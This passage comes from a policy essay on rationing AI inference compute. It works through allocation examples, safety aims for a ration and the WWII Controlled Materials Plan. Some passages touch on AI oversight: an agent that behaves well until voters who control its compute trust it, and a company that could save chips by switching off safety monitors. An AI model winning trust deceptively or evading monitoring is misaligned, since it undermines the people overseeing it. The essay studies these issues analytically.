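| Correct priority list | 0 | 70 | 30 | $1,060 |
| List that mistakes fraud agents for urgent users | 20 | 50 | 30 | $800 |

Price and paid priority do worst, at $740 each. Any price between $4 and $10 clears the market, and the fraudsters would outbid everyone. They would also buy the top rank under paid priority. Equal cuts give every group 77 per cent of what it wanted, which is the wrong amount for each group, but they do better, at $846. A queue in random order would average the same $846, minus the cost of waiting.

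The correct priority list is $214 better than equal cuts, but the list with one wrong label is $46 worse than equal cuts. An allocator who made this mistake at random half the time would still average $930, which beats equal cuts. But once fraudsters learn which description gets an agent into the top class, they will all use it, so the mistake will no longer be random and the result will settle at $800.

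Most of the gain comes from refusing the fraud agents. If the provider turned them away and sold the chips to everyone else at the market price, coding would get 80 units and the hospitals 20, for a total of $1,040. Ranking hospitals above coding adds only $20. The shortage raises the value to society of refusing the fraud agents from $60, with 130 units available, to $300, with 100, because the hospitals get the 20 units.

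A tax and a subsidy could achieve the same result as the priority list. If the government charges fraud agents $15 a unit and pays the hospitals $8 a unit, each group's bid equals its net social value, and the market reaches $1,060. Any tax above $2 together with any subsidy above $6 would give the same result here, so the amounts can be rough. But the tax collector has to know which agents are committing fraud, and the list requires the same information. If the fraudsters pass as hospitals, they collect the subsidy, and the total is $800 again.

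Price and priority can also work together. In *An Economic Framework for Vaccine Prioritization*, Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues (2023) studied how to allocate scarce Covid-19 vaccines, which protect other people as well as the person vaccinated. The allocator groups people by observable traits such as profession, then decides whether to charge each group. Prices help within a group if the people willing to pay most are also those whose vaccination does the most good. Otherwise, the allocator does better to give doses away. Front-line health workers may deserve free doses immediately, because their profession alone shows that vaccinating them protects many others.

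For compute, this suggests using a priority list to rank hospitals against coding companies, and price to allocate compute among coding companies, whose bids probably reflect the value of their work. Fraudsters' bids would be a poor guide to value because the most profitable fraud is likely to be the most harmful.

### Inflated requests, hoarding and resale

When a seller keeps the price low and cuts everyone's order by the same percentage, each user gains by asking for more than they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes this "rationing game" among shops competing for a supplier's stock. If the fraudsters in the example ask for 60 units instead of 20, total requests rise to 170 and everyone gets 59 per cent of their request. The fraudsters receive 35 units, use 20 and leave 15 idle, while the honest groups get less. Net social value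 falls from $846 to about $622. If every group triples its request, everyone gets their original share, but the allocator no longer knows how big the shortage is.

Other ways of cutting orders are harder to game. ZLC, a Spanish logistics institute, compared several for a dairy supplier that cut its retailers' orders proportionally. One of them, the uniform rule, sets the same maximum for everyone and gives users who ask for less what they asked for. Users gain nothing by asking for more than they need, but they can gain by opening a second account, so the allocator has to know who is behind each account.

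Users also stock up when they expect a shortage. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, which uses data on 73 stores and 3,251 products, reports that scarcity at the supplier set off runs as stores rushed to build private stocks. These runs raised the study's measures of the bullwhip effect, the extent to which shipments vary more than sales, by 6 to 19 per cent. Companies cannot store unused chip time, but they can hoard contracts for it, as chip renters did in 2026.

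On a priority list, users overstate their urgency instead of the amount they need. If the allocator accepts too many claims of urgency, demand from the top class exceeds the supply and a top rank no longer guarantees a share, as happened with American military priorities in 1941–42. Some users will also spend money lobbying for a better rank.

Resale can undo a ration completely. Suppose the allocator in the example has a perfect list and gives 30 units to the hospitals and 70 to coding. A unit is worth $4 to the hospitals, but the fraudsters offer them up to $12 for it and the coding companies up to $10. The hospitals sell 20 units to the fraudsters and 10 to the coding companies and keep the money, but the chips end up where price would have put them, at $740. Weitzman made a similar point in 1977. Letting people trade ration tickets leaves both sides of each trade better off, but the good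 may not reach those who need it most.

The allocator can forbid resale, but it must be able to detect it to enforce the ban. Zhu notes that secondary venues already resell inference capacity well below providers' list prices. A hospital with spare tokens could resell them without such a venue by running someone else's requests through its own account, and the provider would see only a hospital using its allotment.

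## Which safety aims a ration could serve, and whether risk follows compute

A ration changes how much compute each user gets, so it can prevent only harm that requires scarce chips. This is the argument's second premise, and whether it is true depends on the allocator's aim. The allocator could have at least five aims: cutting back running agents in an emergency, giving defenders priority access to strong models, capping the number of agents, attaching safety conditions to compute, and reserving compute for safety research.

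### Why a little compute can do a lot of harm

The main objection to rationing for safety is that a ration limits how much compute people use, while harm depends on what they use it for. A token takes the same compute to produce whether it goes into a phishing message or a bug fix. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes researcher Sara Hooker's warning that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker was criticising thresholds on training compute, but her point applies at least as strongly to inference.

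A hypothetical fraud scheme that spends $50,000 on tokens to talk to its victims and earns $2 million makes $40 for every dollar of tokens. The spending looks unremarkable, since an Apple engineer on the reported allowance of $300 a day could spend as much in about eight months of work.

Suppose supply falls by 30 per cent and providers raise the price until demand falls to match. The size of the price rise depends on the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. If e is constant, the price is multiplied by 0.7^(−1/e).

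| Elasticity of demand | Price multiplied by | Scheme's token bill | Left after paying for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | $102,000 | $1.90 million |
| 0.2 | 5.9 | $297,000 | $1.70 million |
| 0.1 | 35 | $1.77 million | $0.23 million |

The scheme would end only if tokens cost 40 times as much as before, which would require a price elasticity of demand just below 0.1. Even the businesses SemiAnalysis described, which get back five to ten times what they spend on AI, would stop buying long before then. Almost all of the 30 per cent cut therefore falls on honest use.

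Equal cuts do slightly better. A 30 per cent cut leaves the scheme with $35,000 of tokens, and if its income falls in proportion, its victims lose $600,000 less. But the scheme would probably drop its least promising targets first, so its income would fall by less than that, and every honest user would also lose 30 per cent of their tokens. To do more, the provider has to recognise the fraud, and it can then close the account whether or not chips are scarce.

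### Harms that do grow with volume

Fraud is hard to limit by rationing because it earns so much per token. Other harms respond to compute in different ways, so the same 30 per cent cut affects them very differently.

| How the harm depends on compute | Example | Effect of a 30% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a small fixed amount | Designing one dangerous pathogen | None |
| Rises with the logarithm of compute | Success at one difficult break-in | 1.5 percentage points lower, if ten times the compute adds 10 points |
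| Rises in proportion | Mass spam | 30% less |
| Rises with the number of pairs of agents | Agents setting off one another's errors | About 51% less |

The logarithm in the second row comes from tests of reasoning models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern mathematically. The last row comes from counting pairs of agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and 700 form 244,650.

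Raising the price of tokens can curb mass spam, as can limiting their quantity. A spammer who earns $1.20 for each dollar spent on tokens would lose money if the price doubled. But small, cheap models write good enough spam, so the spammer may not need the scarce chips.

Very large agent populations could cause harm that testing one model would not reveal. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two such risks. In cascading failures, agents in linked systems such as financial markets react to one another and the damage grows. In a monoculture, one model becomes so dominant that its subtle flaws turn up everywhere. Reducing the number of agents would help with cascades but do little about monoculture, because cutting every model's use by the same percentage leaves the dominant model just as dominant.

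Automated AI research best fits the premise that risk follows compute. Agents that develop new AI systems need strong models, many tokens and more chips for experiments. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's own figures, reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic used Claude to do the grading, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of the company's research compute in one July week. Limiting that share would directly slow the research.

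But developers run research agents internally, so they would have to ration themselves or let an outsider do it. Outsiders have trouble even reporting what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the testing organisation's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

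### Whether a threshold on inference would find the dangerous users

Heavy use of inference compute could still serve as a warning sign. Governments already treat large training runs as one, and several papers from 2026 discuss what to do now that inference also adds capability.

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* adds two problems to the loophole that Ord found in training thresholds. Safety test results go out of date, because a model tested on a small inference budget may do much more on a bigger one. Companies can also hide a model's reasoning from the people meant to audit it. Agents make all of this worse. *The Inference Gap* proposes tests that take the inference budget into account, and logs of the model's reasoning in regulated uses. These reforms would give a regulator more information about a model but wouldn't limit how much inference anyone buys.

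Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark scores across models and estimated that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times more inference, almost exactly the ratio in Ord's rule of thumb. The ratio is smaller in the post's own example, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the bigger model reached with 111,300, which is about 14 times as many.

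Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more compute did better at every inference budget. The plateau may partly reflect how people run the tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that limits on time or on the number of turns can make it look as though extra compute no longer helps a model.

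The exchange rate supports the second premise. If a developer refuses to serve someone, and that person switches to a weaker open model and tries to catch up through inference, they need perhaps 14 to 25 times as many tokens and so depend more heavily on scarce chips. But the effect varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models released on the same day. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller, while on another benchmark the smaller gained more. The disadvantage of using a weak model may also shrink, since Goemans and colleagues point to a new inference technique that let a small open model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

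A threshold on tokens per task might therefore catch someone using an open model for a long cyberattack, but it would miss the fraud scheme. An Apple engineer who used the full allowance on 250 working days would spend $75,000 a year, so any threshold high enough to allow that would also allow a $50,000 fraud.

### An emergency cut in running agents

An emergency cut would stop agents that are already running, in a set order, when something goes wrong. It would limit the damage only if the dangerous agents are on chips the allocator controls and the harm continues for as long as they run, since a cut can't undo a theft that took four seconds.

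Someone also has to notice the problem in time. If it takes 20 hours to spot the problem and one hour to shut the agents down, a switch that works twice as fast shortens the episode from 21 hours to 20.5, so most of the gain would come from better detection.

A broad cut also works poorly when nobody knows which agents are dangerous. Shutting down 30 per cent of agents at random leaves about 70 per cent of the dangerous ones running, so the cut has to be nearly total or the allocator needs some reason to put certain operators first. A provider that can identify bad actions can block only those. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家.

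None of this requires a compute shortage, only a way to stop workloads. OpenAI introduced Control Room on 9 November 2026, describing it as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". When compute is scarce, stopping a workload by mistake costs the provider less but harms the customer more.

### First call on strong models for defenders

AI agents now find large numbers of software flaws that attackers can use. In April 2026, Anthropic was working with leading security companies to patch thousands of previously unknown flaws that its model Claude Mythos had found, as thezvi reported in *OpenAI #16*. When chips are short, a priority list could put such work ahead of ordinary customers' requests.

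Searching for flaws suits extra compute well, because many agents can try different things at once. That is equally true for attackers. In a simple model where both sides search at random, each at a speed proportional to its compute, the chance that the defenders find a particular flaw first is:

defenders' compute ÷ (defenders' compute + attackers' compute)

With three times the attackers' compute, defenders find a given flaw first 75 per cent of the time. If a ration doubles that ratio to six to one, they find it first 86 per cent of the time. But an attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has 20, the chance that the defenders find every one first rises from 0.3 per cent to about 5 per cent. Attackers would still probably find at least one first, although in practice defenders who find some flaws also learn where to look for others.

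Giving defenders priority helps only if a lack of compute is what limits them. Someone has to check each flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it, and compute may not speed up the last step. Attackers would also pose as defenders. Still, priority for defenders holds up better against the main objection than a general cut does, because it requires only that known security teams get more compute, not that attackers run short.

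### A cap on the total number of agents

A cap would suit harms like cascading failures, particularly if they become much more likely above some number of agents. The allocator would need to know roughly what that number is, and so far nobody has a good estimate.

The cap also needs a unit. Because the number of agents per rack varies so widely, a cap on chips would only loosely limit the number of agents. If the cap counted agents instead, operators would have an incentive to merge ten agents into one that does ten jobs.

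Scarcity already acts as a rough cap. Ord expects the first human-level systems to need so much inference compute that companies can run only a limited number of copies, which would soften their initial impact. But this cap loosens quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI ability falls about 73-fold a year at the median. If the whole drop came from needing less chip time, a chip allotment that supported 10,000 agents of a given ability this year would support 730,000 next year. Some of the drop probably comes from thinner profit margins, so the true number would be lower. Still, an allocator would have to tighten a chip cap sharply every year just to hold the number of agents steady.

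### Compute in exchange for safety conditions

An allocator could supply scarce compute only to operators who meet certain conditions, such as naming someone to call in an incident and keeping logs of what their agents do. The shortage gives the allocator bargaining power, because operators who can't buy compute elsewhere are more likely to accept these conditions.

Both honest and dishonest operators can easily meet the conditions. The fraudsters from the earlier example would readily supply a phone number and tidy logs. But the conditions can limit accidents by making it quicker to find out whose agent is misbehaving and what it did.

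Ansari's review of inference controls similarly found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement already have commercial technology behind them, but are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a state-level deployer. Checking customers' identities is also harder for inference than for training, because a few large customers book long training jobs, while inference consists of a great many small requests that programs often generate automatically.

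### Signed compute licences

A more ambitious version builds the condition into the chip. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that a deployed agent should run only while it holds a digitally signed licence that names the model, sets a compute budget and gives an expiry date. The chip itself would check the licence offline and stop when the budget or the time ran out.

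The people whom the agent affects would decide whether to renew the licence. At the start of each period, they spend a special governance currency, which is separate from compute, on either authorising the agent or halting it. Each side's support is:

support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. This formula, borrowed from a method of funding public projects, gives more weight to the number of backers than to their wealth. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The objector has put in more money, 36 against 20, but the supporters' total is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector's is 36, so the agent runs.

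Support must reach a minimum level and exceed opposition by a set margin. The margin for starting an agent is at least as large as the margin for letting it continue. The amount of compute released then rises with net support, up to a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set and no vote can raise. The deployer also posts a bond, which goes to people who objected and suffered verified harm. In return, the deployer's liability is capped at the bond if it stays within the licence.

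The scheme depends on things that don't exist yet or that someone would have to guarantee. Chips with this kind of control are still prototypes. The system has to verify that every voter is a different person. Otherwise, the objector in the example could split the 36 among five false identities and raise the support to (5 × √7.2)² = 180, enough to stop the agent. Whoever holds the signing key has the real authority. A chip can attest which model ran and how much compute it used, but not whether the result did harm, so an auditor or a court has to judge that.

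Chandra and colleagues think the licence suits agents that serve a definable community, whose harms people can reverse, and that need more compute to do more. Agents that allocate a city's electricity or run shared scientific equipment fit well. Consumer chatbots, personal assistants and weapons don't, and they leave catastrophic harm to the safety ceiling instead of the vote. The main unsolved problem is that a capable agent could persuade the voters who control its budget, for example by behaving well until it has won their trust.

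The licence only partly answers the objection about quantity and use. People judge the use, and the chip enforces a quantity based on their judgement of harm. But the design is a mathematical model that nobody has tried on a real agent. The licence also binds because the chip requires it, so it would work as well if chips were plentiful.

### A reserve for safety research

A reserve sets aside compute for AI safety researchers. It works only if they are short of compute, they could do useful work with more, and the allocator keeps its promises. The second premise hardly matters here, because a reserve doesn't depend on denying compute to harmful users.

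The best-known test of the last condition is OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded it less than a year later, when it had about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never came close to getting 20 per cent and that the company's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets.

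Five sources said that access got worse after the board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said it had been bad from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported a figure of about 1 to 2 per cent in 2026, on the company's oldest hardware.

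One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever defined the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent each year, or 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The base matters as much, because the promise covered compute secured by July 2023 and OpenAI's total was growing. If the total grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI expects world supply to grow, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 5 per cent of the 2023 amount each year, which would be only about 0.13 per cent of the company's compute by the fourth year.

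Since then, companies have said more about measuring safety compute than about guaranteeing it. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and that it discussed reserving compute for safety as one possible tool. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute, including what serves customers, would be smaller. Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training does, so the percentage understates the effort. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators check such figures.

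OpenAI has put a large amount of compute into monitoring models, a different kind of safety work from research. In August 2026, it paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The overhead complicates any ration that counts all compute alike, because a company facing a cut could save about a sixth of its chip time by turning the monitors off.

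In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Two months later, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, was still asking companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25 per cent comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes into safety, which is a rough basis for an AI budget, but the proposal ties the promise to a measurable trigger.

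If a reserve is worth having, its chips must come from some other use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Taking chips from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research gives safety work more time to pay off before each new capability arrives, but it also delays better services for customers. So it is better to take chips from customers if finishing the new systems would benefit them greatly. Below a certain benefit, it makes sense to take chips from capability research too.

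In Gan's baseline, giving safety research a large share of compute early, taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cut capability research. The percentages depend on the assumption that safety compute reliably improves safety, which is in doubt, so the comparison between sources of compute is more useful than the size of the effect. Gan also found that committing to a reserve before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also makes models more capable.

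## The Controlled Materials Plan of the Second World War

The US government rationed metals to its whole arms industry during the Second World War, which provides a real case to compare with the models and invented examples. Officials began with priority ratings, switched in 1942 to quotas for individual factories, and in 1943 moved to the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave government departments fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among their contractors.

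### How priority ratings lost their value

Officials began rating military orders in the summer of 1940. Each rated order got a letter, A, B or C, and a number from 1 to 10, and a manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) explains how contractors passed their ratings down the supply chain. A shipyard with an A-1 order could put A-1 on its own orders for steel plate and pumps once an Army or Navy officer had countersigned a form, which the shipyard usually filled in itself. US law still lets the government rate orders.

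By December 1941 the top band covered weapons, merchant ships and machine tools. Locomotives and fire engines were rated A-2 to A-5, and farm machinery and health supplies A-6 to A-10.

The people who assigned priority ratings lost nothing by assigning high ones. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, point out that an official who rated every contract A-1 could escape blame if a delivery was late. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, did the same with their subcontractors' orders. In November 1941, because too many orders were rated A-1, officials divided it into ten ranks from A-1-a to A-1-j. They later added AA and AAA above those. This was priorities inflation, in which each top rating was worth less as officials issued more of them.

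In November 1941, orders rated A-10 or higher took 97.5 per cent of the copper available for allocation. At that rate, they would have used 1,708,000 of the 1,752,000 short tons (of 2,000 pounds each) expected in 1942, leaving 44,000 tons for all other orders. The United States had used about a million tons in 1940.

The attack on Pearl Harbor made things much worse. In the first six months of 1942 the armed services and other buyers placed over $100 billion of war contracts, more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year, according to *Defensive War*, part of the official history that the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946. Ratings had no expiry date, and officials issued them for more metal than had been set aside for each programme, so a top rating became a "hunting license" that did not guarantee delivery. In June 1942, manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications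 for ratings in a week.

Because of the confusion, some locomotive works switched to building tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and scores of production lines stopped that summer for lack of parts.

President Roosevelt set up the War Production Board in January 1942 to run the industrial side of the war. The board found that the armed services' programmes for the year added up to about $60 billion, and it thought industry could manage about $40 billion. If every order had carried the top priority rating, a third would still have gone unfilled, so ratings could help only if officials were willing to give some orders low ones.

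### A quota for every factory

The board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan. Every quarter, each factory filed a return listing its products and their ratings, its orders, its stocks of metal and how much of each material it would need. The board added up the returns, compared the totals with expected supply and told each factory how much it could buy in the next three months. Because one office handled all of a factory's materials, it could avoid allotting steel to a factory that would have no copper to go with it.

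Some manufacturers had joined the scheme voluntarily in December 1941. The board then made it compulsory, but two parts of the official history differ on how widely it applied. *Defensive War* gives about 30,000 plants from the third quarter of 1942, while the later *Full Tide of War* gives about 10,000 larger contractors from October.

Opponents said that manufacturers couldn't fill in the forms, because most did not know how much of each metal went into each rated product. Component makers seldom knew where their parts would end up. New contracts would upset quotas based on old ones, and a factory whose return went missing would have to close, even if it made a vital bombsight part. The scheme's defenders expected industry to learn within a few quarters and planned to hold back a reserve of metal for mistakes. The Army was among the opponents, possibly because the scheme would have replaced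 the priority system that the services had built for themselves.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff, drawing on a 1949 history of the wartime controls, attribute the plan's failure to resistance inside the board and to a staff that was too small and had too little time to organise. In November 1942, TIME wrote that red tape had strangled the plan. The board was preparing a successor within months of making the plan compulsory, so it never had a fair trial, though it did uncover large excess stocks of metal.

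### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Army and Navy's joint munitions board, moved to the War Production Board in September 1942 and produced the Controlled Materials Plan in six weeks. He combined the British method of allocating steel, a proposal from car-industry engineers to give each prime contractor warrants for materials, and the armed services' wish to distribute their own share. The board announced it on 2 November 1942, began it on a trial basis in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July.

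The plan had six main steps.

1. Each claimant agency, a government body that spoke for a group of users, told the board how much steel, copper and aluminium its programmes needed. The first seven included the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute.
2. The board compared these requests with the metal it expected the mills to produce.
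3. A committee of the board set an allotment of each metal for each agency, which then had to shrink its programmes to fit.
4. The agency divided its allotment among its prime contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, that identified the programme and the month.
5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the numbers on to their subcontractors along with their orders.
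6. The mills honoured orders that carried an allotment number and reported their shipments to the board.

Anyone who cheated faced a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

The requests were based on bills of materials, which listed the metal needed to make one unit of a product, including metal lost to scrap and rejected parts. In its instructions to industry, *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), the War Production Board also asked for lead times, the number of months between receiving the metal and delivering the finished item.

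Under this chain of contracts, a firm that sold small quantities to hundreds of customers on the open market would have had to collect a ticket from each one. The board therefore listed such firms' products as Class B and gave the firms allotments directly. Any other product made from the controlled metals was Class A and followed the chain.

Priority ratings no longer affected delivery of the three metals. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, explains that every programme the committee approved had equal standing, although the services still pushed some ahead, such as landing craft before the Normandy invasion. Other materials and most components stayed under the old priority system.

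The new plan also required far fewer central decisions. Gropman lists about 50 classes of steel, copper and aluminium. With 14 agencies, that makes around 700 allotments a quarter, whereas the earlier scheme needed a figure for every material at each of thousands of factories. The board's instructions describe central control over the division among agencies and decentralised responsibility for everything below that. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore call the plan a retreat from central planning, although most historians had treated it as its high point.

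According to Gropman, the plan still occupied thousands of people, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that the files on it in Eberstadt's papers deal almost entirely with the search for staff. The need for staff may explain why eight months passed between the plan's announcement and its compulsory start. Eberstadt had left by then, because Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, fired him in February 1943 during a power struggle with the military.

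### What the steel figures show

For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 per cent more than the 15.4 million the board expected to be available. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's text gives the board's allotment as 16.9 million tons, but their table has 16.7 million, which fits their remark that agencies got about 85 per cent of what they asked for. Either way, the board allotted more steel than it expected to be available, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure.

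The agencies then passed on less than they received. The percentages below are calculated from Landon-Lane and Rockoff's table and show each stage relative to expected supply in that quarter.

| Metal | Requested by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to prime contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 127.5% | 108.6% | 103.3% |
| Alloy steel | 122.2% | 108.2% | 100.3% |
| Copper | 130.5% | 105.4% | 95.9% |
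| Copper-based alloys | 119.6% | 104.2% | 100.2% |
| Aluminium | 102.7% | 93.0% | 87.6% |

Officials called this shrinkage "allotment attrition", and it seems to have continued down the chain, with contractors ordering less from the mills than their tickets allowed. An earlier historian of the Army's supply programme offered four explanations: agencies had exaggerated their needs, their needs had fallen since they asked, they were keeping tickets in reserve, or they had found metal elsewhere. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that only keeping tickets in reserve is consistent with a real shortage. People don't waste valuable ration tickets, so the tickets can't have been worth much.

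This is persuasive for copper and aluminium, because contractors received tickets for less metal than the mills could supply. It is weaker for carbon steel, probably the scarcest of the three metals, because prime contractors still received tickets for 103 per cent of the supply.

Inflated requests hid the size of the shortage here too. Agencies asked for 30 per cent more copper than was available, and then did not hand out all they received.

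### Did the plan win the production battle?

For decades, most historians gave the plan much of the credit for America's wartime output. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", citing a rise in munitions production from just over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. The Army's official history compared the plan's launch with D-Day. Rockoff himself had taken the standard view in a 1984 book.

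Annual totals can't show whether the rise came before or after the plan, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly and quarterly figures. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output was already at 86 per cent of its wartime peak. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war output grew only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

They then ran statistical tests to find months in which output growth changed pace. Total munitions production sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed down around December 1943. Of the seven categories that make up the total, only ammunition sped up in between, and it did so in February 1943, before the plan took effect. A separate test compared growth before and after the plan while allowing for unemployment. The plan was estimated to have raised growth in total munitions output by about 1.2 percentage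 points a month, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could easily have been zero.

The shortage was nearly over. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then fell because customers were ordering less.

The plan might still have helped factories make better use of their metal. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour worked rose about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its peak a few months later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat that as the most the plan could have contributed, and think long production runs of identical ships explain most of it. In aircraft production, the office that allocated aluminium overstated its needs for two quarters, kept what one history called a double set of books, and did not make manufacturers cut back. Aircraft production peaked just two months after these practices ended.

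Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest instead that output rose sharply because firms rushed to win very profitable government contracts, as prospectors had rushed to California in 1849. The weapons arrived in 1943 because it takes a year or more to build a factory and train its workers.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff consider two objections. The first is that firms might have changed their behaviour as soon as the board announced the plan in November 1942. They doubt it, because few people trusted the board by then, and a firm that expected rationing in eight months had a reason to stock up on metal at once. The second is that the plan might have prevented a collapse from the high output of late 1943. They reply that a working factory with staff, suppliers and orders can normally keep going. This reply is weaker because they have no test for it.

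Nelson made a similar criticism in his memoirs. By the time agencies asked for metal, he wrote, they had already signed the contracts and the manufacturers were looking for supplies.

Cutting military programmes to what industry could build probably did more than the tickets to relieve the shortage. The board pressed the services to make these cuts, and on 12 November 1942 the Army reduced its supply programme for the year from $40 billion to $31 billion, about what industry delivered. *Full Tide of War* describes all the other controls as futile without such cuts. After the cuts, the allotments could enforce a total that was roughly possible.

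Later research has touched on the plan only indirectly. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, describes an economy that went from surplus to shortages, hoarding by producers and stop-start production in 1942, which supports the view that Eberstadt had a real problem to solve. But Field dates the peak of economic mobilisation to November 1943, so the plan had only a few months to cause it. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, agrees with Field that there was no production miracle, only hard work and a lot of spending.

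Gropman judges the plan more favorably, and thinks it solved the problem of controlling what industry built because the board could release or withhold metal. The plan could have done this even if it barely changed total output. For AI, that control matters more than total output, because the purpose of rationing would be to control which agents run.

### The plan's return in 1951

The US government used the plan again during the Korean War. According to TIME, the National Production Authority, which then ran industrial controls, announced that it would control steel, copper and aluminium for defence production from 1 July 1951. The plan again replaced a confusing set of stopgap priorities, but this time officials intended to leave civilian producers outside it, to compete for whatever metal remained.

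In the Korean War, officials again tried priorities first, even though they had the earlier Controlled Materials Plan to copy. They reintroduced the plan about a year after the war began, compared with the 19 months between Pearl Harbor and the date it became compulsory in 1943.

### The plan in GPU-hours

A government copying the plan for AI would need a unit to put on the tickets. The obvious choice is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells. The other parts translate roughly as follows.

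| The plan in 1943 | A version for inference compute |
|---|---|
| Steel, copper and aluminium, by shape and alloy | GPU-hours, by type of chip |
| Claimant agency | A public body for each group of users, such as a health department for hospitals |
| Prime contractor | An AI developer, or a large company that runs its own agents |
| Subcontractor | A smaller firm that builds a product on the developer's model |
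| Allotment number | A signed code, attached to each job, that names the programme and the month |
| Mill | A cloud company that owns the chips |
| Bill of materials | An estimate of the GPU-hours a task needs, including failed attempts |
| Class B product | A general chatbot or coding assistant with customers of every kind |

The 3.4 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's estimate could supply about 2.4 billion GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the allocator gave 2 per cent of that, 49 million GPU-hours, to a cybersecurity agency for people who defend computer networks, the agency would divide the hours among security companies. These companies would attach the agency's codes to their jobs, and cloud companies would run only jobs with valid codes. The allotment would keep 68,000 chips busy all month, enough to run about 280,000 agents with very long contexts or 3.4 million with shorter ones,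 at the earlier estimates of agents per rack.

Parts of a similar plan for compute would be easier to run than they were in 1943. Cloud companies already meter chip time, and a digital signature is harder to forge than a number on an order form. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a government could reach much of the supply through them, as the wartime plan did through the metal mills.

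### Who would be the claimants?

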